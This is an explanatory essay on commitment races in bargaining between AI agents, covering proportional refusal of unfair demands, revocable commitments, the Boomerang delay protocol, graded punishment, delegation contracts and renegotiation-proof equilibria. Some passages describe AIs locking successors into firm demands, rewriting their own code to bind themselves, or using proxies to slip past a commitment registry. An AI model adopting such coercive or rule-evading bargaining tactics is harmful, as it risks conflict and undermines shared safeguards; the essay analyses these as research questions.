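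Clippy may have a second reason to opt out. The procedure makes disagreement less harmful, so Friendly might demand more once Clippy has joined. Friendly could promise not to, but this is harder to verify than an ordinary promise because Clippy would need to check what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out. The same difficulty affects programs that renegotiate when their demands are incompatible.

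### How strong the deterrent is

People already refuse unfair offers at some cost to themselves. Yudkowsky cites acceptance rates from experiments with the $10 game, and the table compares these rates with his formula.

| The responder is offered | People accept | Demander's average with people | Yudkowsky's formula accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | always |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
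| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% |

Making very low offers to these people is unprofitable, because they reject such offers much more often than the formula prescribes. They also seem to react to what the demander could have offered, since they are far more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter doesn't allow higher offers. This shows that a population can sustain costly refusals without any theory of them, but not whether AIs would share a standard as widely accepted as an even split.

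People's harshness toward unfair offers may serve a purpose if some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. A demander who can't tell doves from other responders may make unfair offers to everyone. In Yudkowsky's example, a responder accepts $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70%, so the demander averages $4.90, slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove who accepts $3 with a probability of 90%, the demander averages more than $5 by offering $3.

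Under the formula itself, even fewer doves are enough to make unfair demands profitable. It makes a demand for $9 worth $4.97, only three cents less than a fair demand. If doves accept everything, fewer than one dove in a hundred responders would make the $9 demand more profitable than the fair one. Against people who accept $1 only 20% of the time, it would be more profitable only if more than 40% of responders were doves. But those people lose 80% of their deals with anyone who has already committed to such a demand. Refusing more often than the formula requires therefore does more to deter an opponent who hopes to meet a dove, but it causes more conflict when deterrence fails.

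The responder also needs its refusals to be final. A commenter on Samin's post described a demander who asks for $9, succeeds half the time, and offers an even split whenever the responder refuses. The demander averages $7 and the responder $3. Samin suggested that a responder who expects further offers should reject the early ones outright, explain its policy, and use the lottery only for the demander's last offer. The commenter who had raised the question of repeated offers objected that an honest counterpart may return with a better offer because its alternative turned out worse than it had hoped. The responder loses such deals if it refuses to reopen talks, but agreeing to reopen them may encourage greedy opening demands. This is a problem for the hope that capable agents will avoid conflict by renegotiating.

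### Would capable agents all bargain this way?

An agent that expects proportional refusal has little to gain from committing early, so the policy could give agents the preference for flexibility that the reply depends on, but only if they expect the policy. DiGiovanni argues that it prevents conflict only if the other side best-responds to it, or if nearly all capable agents adopt it and agree about what is fair.

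He sees no reason to be confident that the other side will best-respond. The responder has decided not to adapt to its opponent's demand, because agents who adapt get exploited. The opponent can reason in the same way. It may think that many agents will give in to a demand they can't influence, and so commit to $9 without considering what this particular responder will do. When the two meet, the responder refuses 45% of the time, leaving both with nothing. The demander's gamble may still have been a good one when it committed.

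A researcher from the Center on Long-Term Risk made a similar objection to Samin. Threateners and their targets face the same choice about whether to let their strategies depend on the other side's. Cooperation among potential targets, for example, might make peace more likely, but other factors might favour the threateners.

Fair demands may have some advantage over aggressive ones. DiGiovanni accepts that they are safer because more kinds of agents will agree to them, and he suspects that only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would gamble on a very aggressive demand. Kokotajlo adds that bullying becomes less attractive as an agent expects to meet more opponents who resist it. Both think these considerations make conflict less likely, but neither thinks they rule it out.

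DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that capable agents will all arrive at the same policy. Agents may have to bargain before they are capable enough to converge. Two agents that accept the same decision theory may still differ in how they model a situation, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories or starting assumptions may learn to bargain differently. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni still held that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on a fair split.

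Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that such agents would do so badly. He began working on decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational superintelligences, who each know that the other is one, would have to betray each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races, especially when the reasoning implies that the agent who thinks less will win. DiGiovanni replies that bargaining problems, unlike a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, often have several outcomes that look fair, and that agents in a commitment race choose their policies before they have common knowledge of each other. He suggests that they really disagree about whether superintelligent agents will share one decision procedure, and notes that well-informed people still disagree about the foundations of decision theory.

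Martín Soto, another decision theory researcher, pointed out that an opponent can use Yudkowsky's method against the responder's idea of fairness. Suppose B wants A to regard $6 for B and $4 for A as fair. B adopts a policy of dealing normally with anyone who reliably accepts that split. If A follows the 5/6 rule instead, B walks away from half the deals that A would have accepted. A's average falls from about $3.30 to $1.70, so A's best response is to adopt B's standard and get $4. If A keeps to the 5/6 rule, B also loses, averaging $2.50. Each side is then accepting losses to change the other's behaviour, and Soto sees no neutral reason why one of them should be the one to adapt.

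Yudkowsky argued that capable agents would each bargain in a way that gives the other no reason to try to outsmart it, instead of playing a game that the more sophisticated player wins. If an opponent were foolish enough to try anyway, such an agent could refuse anything below $9, and no amount of sophistication would help the opponent. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could behave like this, but asked why most of them would. In his view, the idea that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, and agents may not share it. A young superintelligence that thinks most others are simulating it and adapting to it has a reason to be stubborn. And when a deal fails, the agent that refused loses along with its stubborn opponent.

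The two continued the argument under Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Yudkowsky wrote that a rational agent should never need to avoid information, because it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said it is hard to choose that response in advance. An agent that lets its actions depend on what the other side does will do better against some opponents but is open to exploitation by others. The right balance depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash, even if both follow Yudkowsky's advice.

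Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, raised a more basic problem. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn the example into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 with little progress, and he wasn't sure that a good solution existed. He thought every agent might just try to win the race by being as clever as possible, or agents might end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading.

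Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve a structural problem. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, and had no good way to derive one from first principles. His *Ultimatum Game* page says that when two agents who both follow logical decision theory meet, each would like to be the one that "logically" committed first, and that no formal solution to this had been derived from scratch. The worked example is thus good evidence that an agent need not be a coward, but much weaker evidence that all capable agents will settle on the same alternative to cowardice.

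Greater intelligence might eventually close the gap, but Soto questions whether we can rely on it. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself. He thinks reaching efficient bargains is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents will find better ways both to coordinate and to claim a slightly larger share. Capability alone would solve the problem only if agents' ability to coordinate improved faster than their ability to claim more.

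## Commitments that can be revised or delayed

An agent that refuses unfair demands still has to decide in advance what it considers fair, and agents with different standards of fairness will fail to reach some deals with each other. Perhaps an agent should decide less in advance, either by committing to a procedure and leaving the terms open or by making a demand it can still withdraw.

### Committing to a procedure

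In reply to Kokotajlo's post, Clifton suggested that an agent could commit early to a way of bargaining with whomever it later meets. The two agents would first agree on a shared model of the world, using whatever each had learned by then, and would then apply a formula such as the Nash bargaining solution. The agent could keep learning without weakening its commitment, so it would not have to choose between thinking longer and committing early.

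Suppose A and B are dividing a pie of 10 slices and value every slice equally. Nash's formula gives each agent what it would get from conflict, plus half of the remaining slices. A believes conflict would be worth 3 slices to A and 1 to B, so it calculates a split of 6 for A and 4 for B. B believes the reverse, so it calculates 6 for itself. If each commits to its own figure as a fixed demand, they demand 12 slices in total. If they instead commit to settling on one estimate and applying the formula to it, their shares add up to 10.

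Clifton acknowledged that the agents would still have to agree on a formula. Kokotajlo's two AIs could agree about every fact and still fight over whether to use Nash's formula or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The agents would also need compatible ways of building the shared model, and each would have a stake in the result. In the example, each agent gets two more slices under its own estimate than under the other's, so they may end up bargaining over the estimate.

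Clifton therefore wanted an escape clause. The agent would have a "deliberation module", a trusted part of itself that generates and examines arguments. It would follow its protocol unless this module accepted the other side's reasons for doing something else. Clifton said he didn't know how to build such a module.

Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable, but had many questions about the details. He thought it would have to accommodate agents with other protocols, and cooperative agents that don't want to agree on a model of the world. He was also wary because several commitments he had once thought good had turned out to be dangerous. Clifton agreed that someone should formalize such commitments and find out what they guarantee. Kokotajlo liked the deliberation module, provided it was neither a coward nor a bully. He thought it should reason about universal principles and natural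 meeting points, not about which conclusion would benefit it most given what it expects of others.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the other side explains that it has demanded 9 slices and destroyed its own ability to accept less. If the agent's module weighs consequences, this is a good reason to take 1 slice. Ignoring such reasons protects the agent from exploitation, but its demand then no longer depends on the other side's, and the two demands can be incompatible.

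### Mistakes and deliberate firmness

DiGiovanni separates two ways agents can end up with incompatible demands. They may have overlooked something when they committed, or they may have kept their demands independent of each other on purpose. The freedom to revise a commitment helps with oversights, such as when an AI has defined bullying by Nash's formula only because it had never heard of another.

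In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe an agent that can correct for possibilities it overlooked when it made a commitment. They point out that an agent with limited abilities may not think of a possibility at all, which is worse than thinking it unlikely. A commitment race might push an early AI to become updateless, and so to fix its policy, while it is still unaware of much that matters. When their "open-minded" agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises the probabilities it started from and asks whether its commitment would have been good given the revised probabilities.

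A commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, the authors replied that the agent gives up no expected value in the sense that matters, because it does what it would have committed to at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.

Even a good revision can come too late. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post wanted to add a clause to his commitments for things he hadn't thought of, but then realized that in acausal bargaining, the other side might simulate only the first 100 steps of an agent's reasoning. If the agent realizes its mistake at step 101, the other side never finds out. A car dealer creates the same problem with an offer that the customer must accept at once, because she can use only the thinking she has already done.

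Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could keep learning without giving others an advantage if it avoided thinking in detail about what potential exploiters might commit to. It would first study bargaining in general and adopt a policy with good properties, and only then look at its opponents. This should prevent many foolish commitments. But it works by keeping the agent's demand independent of everyone else's, so two careful agents could still make incompatible demands.

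DiGiovanni considers such clashes the fundamental problem, because an agent may not want its demand to depend on the other side's, even if it has thought of every relevant formula and contingency.

Another of Kokotajlo's commenters argued that conditional commitments remove the danger, because an agent can always add "unless I find an agent with commitment X". Kokotajlo answered that the agent still has to choose its exceptions, and may need a long time to think of the right ones. While thinking, it may realize that a certain type of agent will threaten it whatever it does, and if it is a coward, it will make an exception for that type.

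### Firm and revocable demands

A small game shows how much revocable demands matter. Two agents, A and B, are dividing a pie of 10. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between a firm demand for 6 and a revocable demand, which it will lower if it finds the other's demand is firm. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B's demand is revocable | B's demand is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A's demand is revocable** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
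| **A's demand is firm** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, so two of its equilibria have one agent of each kind. In the third, which treats both agents alike, each is firm with a probability *p* at which the two choices are worth the same on average:

6(1 − *p*) = 5(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, so *p* = 1/5.

Each agent is firm 20% of the time, conflict occurs 4% of the time, and each averages 4.8 slices. With revocable demands, the agents therefore lose only 4% of the pie, even though neither can see what the other has chosen.

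Now suppose the firm demand is 9, which leaves 1 for a revocable opponent. Each agent is then firm 80% of the time, and conflict occurs 64% of the time. The same calculation gives the following results for demands in between.

| Firm demand | Each agent is firm | Conflict | Each agent averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

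A larger demand makes firmness more attractive in two ways. A firm agent facing a revocable opponent now gains 4 slices over an even split, up from 1. A revocable agent facing a firm opponent now saves only 1 slice by giving way, down from 4.

The mild result for demands of 6 also assumes that nobody can ask for more. Suppose B is firm on 6 in 20% of cases and revocable in the rest. A firm demand for 9 by A would clash with B's demand as often as a firm demand for 6, but would average 7.2 slices instead of 4.8. So agents who give way to any firm demand invite larger ones. They could discourage larger demands by refusing them more often, as under proportional refusal, but their own demands would then be only partly revocable.

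In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60%. DiGiovanni considers making these demands revocable as a remedy. Each AI could tell its successor to demand 60% unless the successor verifies that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI might expect the other side to see this clause and exploit it by demanding a lot, and so keep its own commitment unconditional.

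If B can see that A's demand is revocable, B's best choice is a firm demand, and A gets 4 slices. If B can see that A's demand is firm, B's best choice is a revocable one, and A gets 6. When the firm demand is 9, A gets 1 slice in the first case and 9 in the second. As in Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, an agent has more reason to be firm when others can inspect it, as long as it can bind itself before they choose. Renegotiation programs are meant to avoid this weakness of revocable demands by keeping the original demand and changing only what happens after a clash.

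### A mandatory delay

Agents might also agree that no commitment becomes binding immediately. Clifton mentored work on a protocol like this, called Boomerang. Under it, if a driver in a game of Chicken threw the steering wheel out of the window, it would come back once, and the driver could catch it or let it go.

The protocol needs a system where agents register their commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body. Everyone must be able to agree on when each commitment appeared. Committing through the system must also be easier or more credible than committing outside it.

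1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, and no agent can shorten the period.
2. Before the period ends, the agent decides whether to keep the commitment or withdraw it. It submits this decision in a scrambled form that others can't read but can later check. If anyone else learns the decision early, that party can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's period ends first.

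The second rule prevents an agent from announcing early that it will hold firm. If Alice tells Bob that she has decided to go straight, Bob can cancel her commitment.

The proposal illustrates the rules with a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who swerves loses 20, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10. The tentative period lasts one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start. Bob hasn't seen this and does the same a second later. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash. Under Boomerang, both know that Alice was first, so only Bob may make his decision conditional. He submits "if Alice doesn't withdraw, I withdraw", and she submits a decision to hold firm. When the system reveals both decisions, Bob swerves and loses 20, while Alice gains 10.

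A fourth rule lets them look for a better outcome. At 37 seconds, Bob thinks of a deal in which both drivers stop, Bob publicly declares Alice the braver one, and he pays her 1. This would give Alice 11 and cost Bob only 1. But Alice's period ends before Bob's new commitment binds, so if she withdrew first, Bob could break his word. The fourth rule lets Bob allow Alice's earlier decision to depend on his later one. She then withdraws only if he goes through with the deal, and both are better off. Alice may also reject Bob's permission, because an agent that can't adapt to others is in a stronger position.

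Boomerang thus removes a gamble but orders agents by when they commit, so they will race to commit first. Its designer accepted this and tried to make sure that speed would not matter afterwards. But a second race soon appeared, because an agent that submits its scrambled decision immediately after committing hints that it doesn't intend to withdraw. Each agent would therefore want to submit as early as possible. The proposed fix is to accept decisions only after part of the tentative period has passed. The fourth rule also lets Alice keep rejecting Bob's offers in the hope of a better one until no time remains. The designer suggested a deadline for offers and a minimum wait before Alice may reject one, so that both would know which offer was the last.

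Whether agents would join the protocol depends on how fast they expect to be. In the game with firm demands for 6, the agent that comes first gets 6 and the other gets 4. Without the protocol, each averages 4.8 in the symmetric equilibrium, so an agent gains by joining if it has more than a 40% chance of being first. With demands for 9, the threshold falls to 10% because agents do so badly without the protocol. In either case, an agent that is certain to be slower does better by not joining. The designer recommended adopting such a protocol early, before the agents know who will have the advantage.

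The first agent can also demand as much as it likes. A split of 9 to 1 is efficient, so the second agent can't propose any change that both would welcome. The second agent may be tempted to hold firm anyway, since it has only 1 slice to lose. The designer thought this much less likely than in ordinary Chicken, because everyone knows who was first and expects the other to yield. But he noted that an agent might hold firm to build a ruthless reputation that would help it later. Making the agents anonymous would remove this incentive, along with any benefit from a good reputation.

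Boomerang's success depends largely on agents having to commit through the shared system. An AI that can bind itself by rewriting its own code, and can prove to others that it has done so, can commit outside the system. Even inside the system, an agent could announce its decision and hire a trustworthy proxy to scramble and submit it. Bob would believe the announcement but couldn't prove that he knew the decision, so he couldn't cancel the commitment. The designer asked readers how to prevent this. Participants could agree to penalize commitments made elsewhere, but punishing others burdens the punisher, and each would prefer someone else to do it. In acausal bargaining, the agents have no common registry or clock.

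### Taking time and limiting the damage

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes an approach that doesn't require a shared system. A rule for graded punishment limits the damage if agents guess each other's demands slightly wrong before they commit.

Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. After the first step, each has 49% and is 2 points short, so each destroys 1 more point of the other's share. Both are now 3 points short, so each destroys another half point, and so on. They end up with 47% each.

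The extra punishment is meant to deter gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping the other side had asked for only 30%. If the gamble failed, the agent would still get 49%, as much as it could have got by asking for less. With the extra punishment, demanding 70% causes a shortfall of 21 points for the other side, and the agent loses a further 10.5 points, leaving it with at most 38.5%. If the two sides' demands total less than 100%, backup commitments divide the remainder.

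For every percentage point by which the two demands together exceed 100%, the rule destroys 3% of the pie. Two demands for 51% total 102%, so 6% of the pie is lost. Two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%, which is still much better than war. If each side demanded two thirds, nothing would be left. The scheme therefore works well only if the demands are nearly compatible, and the post simply assumes that superintelligent agents will guess well.

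The author's confidence fell quickly. In an update on 13 April, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75% and warned that agents might accidentally imagine each other in enough detail to be influenced before they had committed. Three days later, the author reported the potentially fatal flaw, the exception for opponents who became immovable without foreseeing it.

Suppose B has locked in a demand for 60%. A gets 40% by yielding and less under graded punishment, so A seems to lose nothing by making an exception and yielding to B. But if many agents make this exception, committing blindly becomes advantageous again and the commitment race resumes.

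A commenter had already argued, much as Samin did about boulders, that refusing an immovable opponent punishes whoever decided to make it immovable. The author came to think this might be a better argument than the original, but it requires an explanation of how A's refusal could influence an opponent too simple to predict A. The author suggested that both agents' decisions might rest on simple rules that even the simpler agent could imagine. The updated post supports a weaker claim than the one in its title. If both sides have raced and their commitments overlap a little, graded punishment can keep the overlap from becoming a disaster.

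### Delegates whose contracts can change

An AI that builds a successor to carry out a demand resembles a person who hires a negotiator and gives him strict instructions. Economists have studied whether such instructions have any effect if the person and the negotiator can secretly change them later.

*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) gives an example in which player 1 proposes a division of 3 units and can keep either 2 or 1. Player 2 can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Player 2 would accept either offer, so player 1 keeps 2. Suppose player 2 instead hires a delegate under a contract that rewards the delegate for refusing an offer of 1 unit and accepting an offer of 2. If player 1 sees the contract and nobody can change it, player 1 keeps only 1 unit.

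But suppose player 2 and the delegate can renegotiate once the offer is on the table. If the offer is low, they get nothing by refusing it and 1 unit to share by accepting it, so they cancel the contract and accept. Player 1 foresees this and makes the low offer, so the contract has no effect.

In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) found that renegotiation can undermine a contract that a firm signs with its workers to deter a competitor. The contract might commit the firm to producing so much that entering the market would be unprofitable. Once the competitor has entered, however, the firm and its workers would both gain from a less aggressive contract. If they have the same information, they switch to one, so the original contract doesn't deter entry.

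If an AI can always renegotiate with its successor, nobody needs to take the successor's demand seriously, so the AI gains nothing by locking it in early. But this result requires renegotiation to be easy, and fairly small obstacles can restore the commitment. In Dewatripont's model, private information held by the firm or its workers is enough. The party without the information can't tell whether a proposed change benefits both, so some changes that would benefit both never happen.

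Gerratana and Koçkesen show how this works when player 2 can't see player 1's offer. The delegate collects whatever the deal brings and owes player 2 a payment of 2 if he accepts and 0.5 if he refuses. After a high offer, he breaks even by accepting and loses 0.5 by refusing. After a low offer, he would lose 1 by accepting, so he refuses. He and player 2 would now both gain if he accepted and paid her, say, 0.8. But he would also like to pay her less after a high offer, and she can't tell which offer he has received, so she rejects any change that would pay her less than 2. Player 1 therefore has to make the high offer, even though the contract can be renegotiated at any time. Gerratana and Koçkesen credit this result for the bargaining game to Michael Katz.

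Hidden information doesn't always protect a commitment. In another of their examples, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which, and player 2 orders her delegate to insist on her favourite. If player 1 has already chosen the other option, the delegate can offer player 2 a flat payment of 2.5 in exchange for permission to choose either option. She was expecting 2, so she accepts without needing to know what player 1 did, and her commitment no longer binds the delegate.

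Other players may not be able to read the contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a secret contract doesn't change the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, and in that sense can't serve as a commitment, if everyone knows that a contract could solve the usual problems between employer and delegate and that the two have the same attitudes to income and effort. But these conditions usually don't hold. Employers then write terms to motivate the delegate or share risk with him, and those terms may commit him as a side effect.

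Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, add that others may draw conclusions from the decision to hire a delegate. In their bargaining example, a responder who would normally get $1 out of $6 pays for a delegate under a contract that the proposer can't see. The proposer can infer that the delegate has orders to refuse $1, since there would be no reason to pay for one who would accept it, and so offers $5. They assume that nobody renegotiates once play has begun. Under that assumption, an AI that visibly built a special negotiator might gain an advantage even if nobody could inspect its code.

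Delay can also discourage renegotiation. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller who sends an intermediary to bargain with a buyer. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate with the seller, but this takes time, and the delay preserves part of the commitment. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains by delegating.

Two AIs might renegotiate with their successors much faster than people do, and might have fewer secrets from them. But an AI that wants its demand to stand has a reason to deliberately make renegotiation harder. It could arrange not to learn what the other side has offered, or build a successor that ignores further messages.

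Easy renegotiation would also weaken agents that only want to defend themselves. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's example, player 2 uses a delegate to resist a low offer, but when renegotiation undoes the delegate's contract, player 1 keeps two thirds of the total. A policy of refusing unfair demands would fail in the same way if the agent could quietly let its negotiator abandon the policy whenever refusing would leave the agent worse off than accepting.

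If both sides have built successors with firm demands for 6 slices, being able to release them from those demands doesn't settle which side should do it. If only one AI releases its successor, it gets 4 slices and the other gets 6. If both do, they can split the pie evenly, and if neither does, they get nothing. These are the payoffs of the original game between firm and revocable demands, which the AIs now have to play later. If one AI has made its successor impossible to release and the other knows this, the AI that can still back down will have to settle for 4.

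## Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated games

Two agents who interact repeatedly and can talk after every round can abandon any plan that has turned out badly for both. In the 1980s, economists worked out which agreements such agents would keep even though they could renegotiate. Their theory seems to favour the reply, because the agents it describes never stay in a conflict when both could switch to something better. But these agents also cancel punishments that would have deterred them from cheating, and the economists assumed that renegotiation succeeds.

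### A punishment that both players would cancel

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Debraj Ray, 2006) gives an example in which two players play the following game twice and each adds up their payoffs from the two rounds.

| | B plays X | B plays Y | B plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays X** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays Y** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays Z** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose X, each gets 4, but either could get 5 by switching to Y. In a single round, the best agreement they would keep is therefore for both to play Y, where each gets 3 and neither gains by switching. A second round makes it possible to sustain X in the first. They agree to play X first, then Y if both kept to the agreement and Z if either cheated. A player who keeps to the agreement gets 4 + 3 = 7, while one who cheats gets 5 + 1 = 6, so neither cheats. The threat is credible in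 the usual sense, because a player who expects the other to play Z does best by playing Z too.

Suppose A has cheated and the players can talk again before the second round. Playing Z would give them 1 each, and playing Y would give them 3 each. Nothing they do can change the first round, so they agree to forget it and play Y. But if A expects this, cheating gives A 5 + 3 = 8, which is more than 7. B can work this out too, so they can't sustain an agreement to start with X. The best they can do is play Y twice, for a total of 6 each, which is 1 less than they could each get if they couldn't talk again.

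### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

A strategy for a repeated game specifies what a player does after every possible history, including those that arise only if somebody cheats. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if, after every history, neither player would gain by being the only one to depart from it. The agreement to start with X meets this condition, but the agreement fails once the players can depart from it together.

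Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore add a requirement. A continuation equilibrium is what an equilibrium prescribes from some point onward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria is better for both players than another. Otherwise, players who had reached the worse one could both gain by switching to the better one, which they already regard as credible. Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the same definition.

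This condition is weak because it compares an equilibrium's continuations only with each other. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it also has no continuation that is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The two conditions give different results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
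| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players defect in every round, whatever has happened before. They each get 0 in every round, but the plan is weakly renegotiation-proof because it contains nothing better for them to switch to. If the players are patient enough to sustain cooperation, it isn't strongly renegotiation-proof, because both could gain by adopting a different plan.

Farrell and Maskin describe the weak concept as a compromise about how much the past matters. If the past didn't matter at all, no player could punish another, and repetition would not help them cooperate. Under their definition, the continuation the players follow can depend on history, as long as no other available continuation is better for both.

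### How to punish a cheat without hurting the victim

The familiar way to sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is to threaten permanent mutual defection after any cheating. Whether this deters a player depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A cheater gets 3 once and then nothing, while an honest player gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − *δ*) in total. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as cheating if *δ* is at least 1/3.

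This threat fails even the weak test. After A cheats, the plan gives both players 0 in every later round, but it gives them 2 each as long as nobody cheats. Both would rather return to cooperation, and A knows this, so A has no reason to fear the threat.

A milder punishment works better. For one round, the cheater cooperates while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Later rounds |
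|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A cheats in round 1 | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

A gains 1 in the first round by cheating and loses 3 in the second. A doesn't benefit from cheating if 3*δ* is at least 1, which means *δ* is at least 1/3, the same threshold as before.

A must also be willing to go through with its own punishment. If it defected in round 2, it would get 0 instead of −1, but the punishment would restart in round 3, where A would get −1 instead of 2. It would again gain 1 now and lose 3 a round later, so it accepts the punishment under the same condition.

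The punishment survives renegotiation because B profits from it. If A proposes skipping the punishment, B refuses, because B would get 2 in round 2 instead of 3. This equilibrium is also strongly renegotiation-proof, since no other plan would make both players better off at any point.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) report in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that Eric van Damme showed cooperation can be sustained at exactly the same discount factors with renegotiation as without it, although early notes on the subject had claimed the opposite.

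Their general result, Theorem 1, extends this idea to other two-player games. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the average payoffs that the players want to sustain, each above the level to which a hostile opponent could hold that player. Let *a*¹ be a pair of actions for punishing player 1. While they play it, player 2 earns *g*₂(*a*¹), and the most that player 1 could get by cheating on it is *c*₁(*a*¹). Define *a*², *g*₁(*a*²) and *c*₂(*a*²) in the same way for punishing player 2. If the players can find punishments for which

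*c*₁(*a*¹) < *v*₁ and *g*₂(*a*¹) ≥ *v*₂,

*c*₂(*a*²) < *v*₂ and *g*₁(*a*²) ≥ *v*₁,

then a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium with these payoffs exists whenever *δ* is close enough to 1. Conversely, all weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs meet these conditions if we replace "<" with "≤".

In words, each player needs a way to punish the other that keeps the offender below its normal payoff, even if the offender resists as well as it can, and leaves the punisher no worse off than usual. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a punished player can get at most 0, less than the normal 2, while the punisher gets 3. The players repeat the punishment for enough rounds to cancel the gain from cheating, and start again if the offender resists. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) corrects a mistake in one step of the proof and confirms that the conditions are sufficient.

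### Games where renegotiation does more damage

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an unusually favourable case, because the punisher can hold a cheater to the worst payoff that anyone could force on them and still earn more than under any agreement. In most games, the need to reward the punisher rules out some agreements that patient players could otherwise sustain.

Farrell and Maskin apply this to two firms that secretly collude to keep prices high. If each firm chooses how much to produce, a firm that has been cheated can punish the cheater by producing a lot while the cheater sells little. This punishment works as long as each firm normally gets more than a ninth of the joint profit. Under the strong concept, the firms can sustain full collusion only if each gets more than a quarter of that profit.

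Punishment is harder if the firms compete by setting prices and the one with the lower price takes the whole market. The punisher has to charge a profitable price, or it would earn less than by forgiving the cheater. But the cheater can then undercut that price slightly and take almost all of the profit. The punisher can reduce this risk by choosing its price at random, so that the cheater doesn't know what to undercut. Even then, full collusion works only if each firm normally gets at least about 32% of the profit. Patient firms can therefore sustain an 80 to 20 split only if they can't renegotiate. If the firms are patient enough, no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists.

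Some of these results depend on details of the model. If firms never randomize, Farrell and Maskin's conditions rule out all collusion on price. Andersson (2008), in *Bargaining and Communication in Games*, showed that this no longer holds if prices can change only in fixed steps, as they do in any real currency. Renegotiation then rules out none of the relevant outcomes.

The most extreme example is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. If both players choose at random, each averages 1/3, because they tie a third of the time. They could average about 1/2 each by taking turns to win. Patient players could enforce this by threatening to go back to random play, but carrying out the threat would hurt both players, so they would renegotiate instead.

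No other punishment works either. If B tries to punish A, A can respond so that it wins at least as often as B would have under the punishment. A punishment that leaves B no worse off than usual therefore can't push A's payoff below B's normal payoff. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the two players must get equal payoffs after every history. If one continuation gave them both more than another, they would switch to it, so every continuation must give them the same payoff. Cheating then doesn't lower a player's future payoff, and each player gets 1/3.

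This game is an exception. Evans and Maskin (1989) note in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that small changes to its payoffs restore cooperation. They prove that in almost all two-player games, patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient.

In games with a known last round, renegotiation can cause cooperation to break down at regular intervals. In Ray's example, a borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty, and the lender can also insist that later loans go into a worse project. The worse project hurts the borrower but costs the lender nothing, so the lender has no reason to cancel the punishment.

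Suppose the interest rate is 10%, the penalty is 110, and the better project earns the borrower an extra 55 cents for every dollar borrowed. In the last round, only the penalty discourages default, so the lender can safely lend 100. One round earlier, a defaulter would also lose the extra 55 from the final loan, so the lender can lend 150. By the same reasoning, it can lend 225 a round before that.

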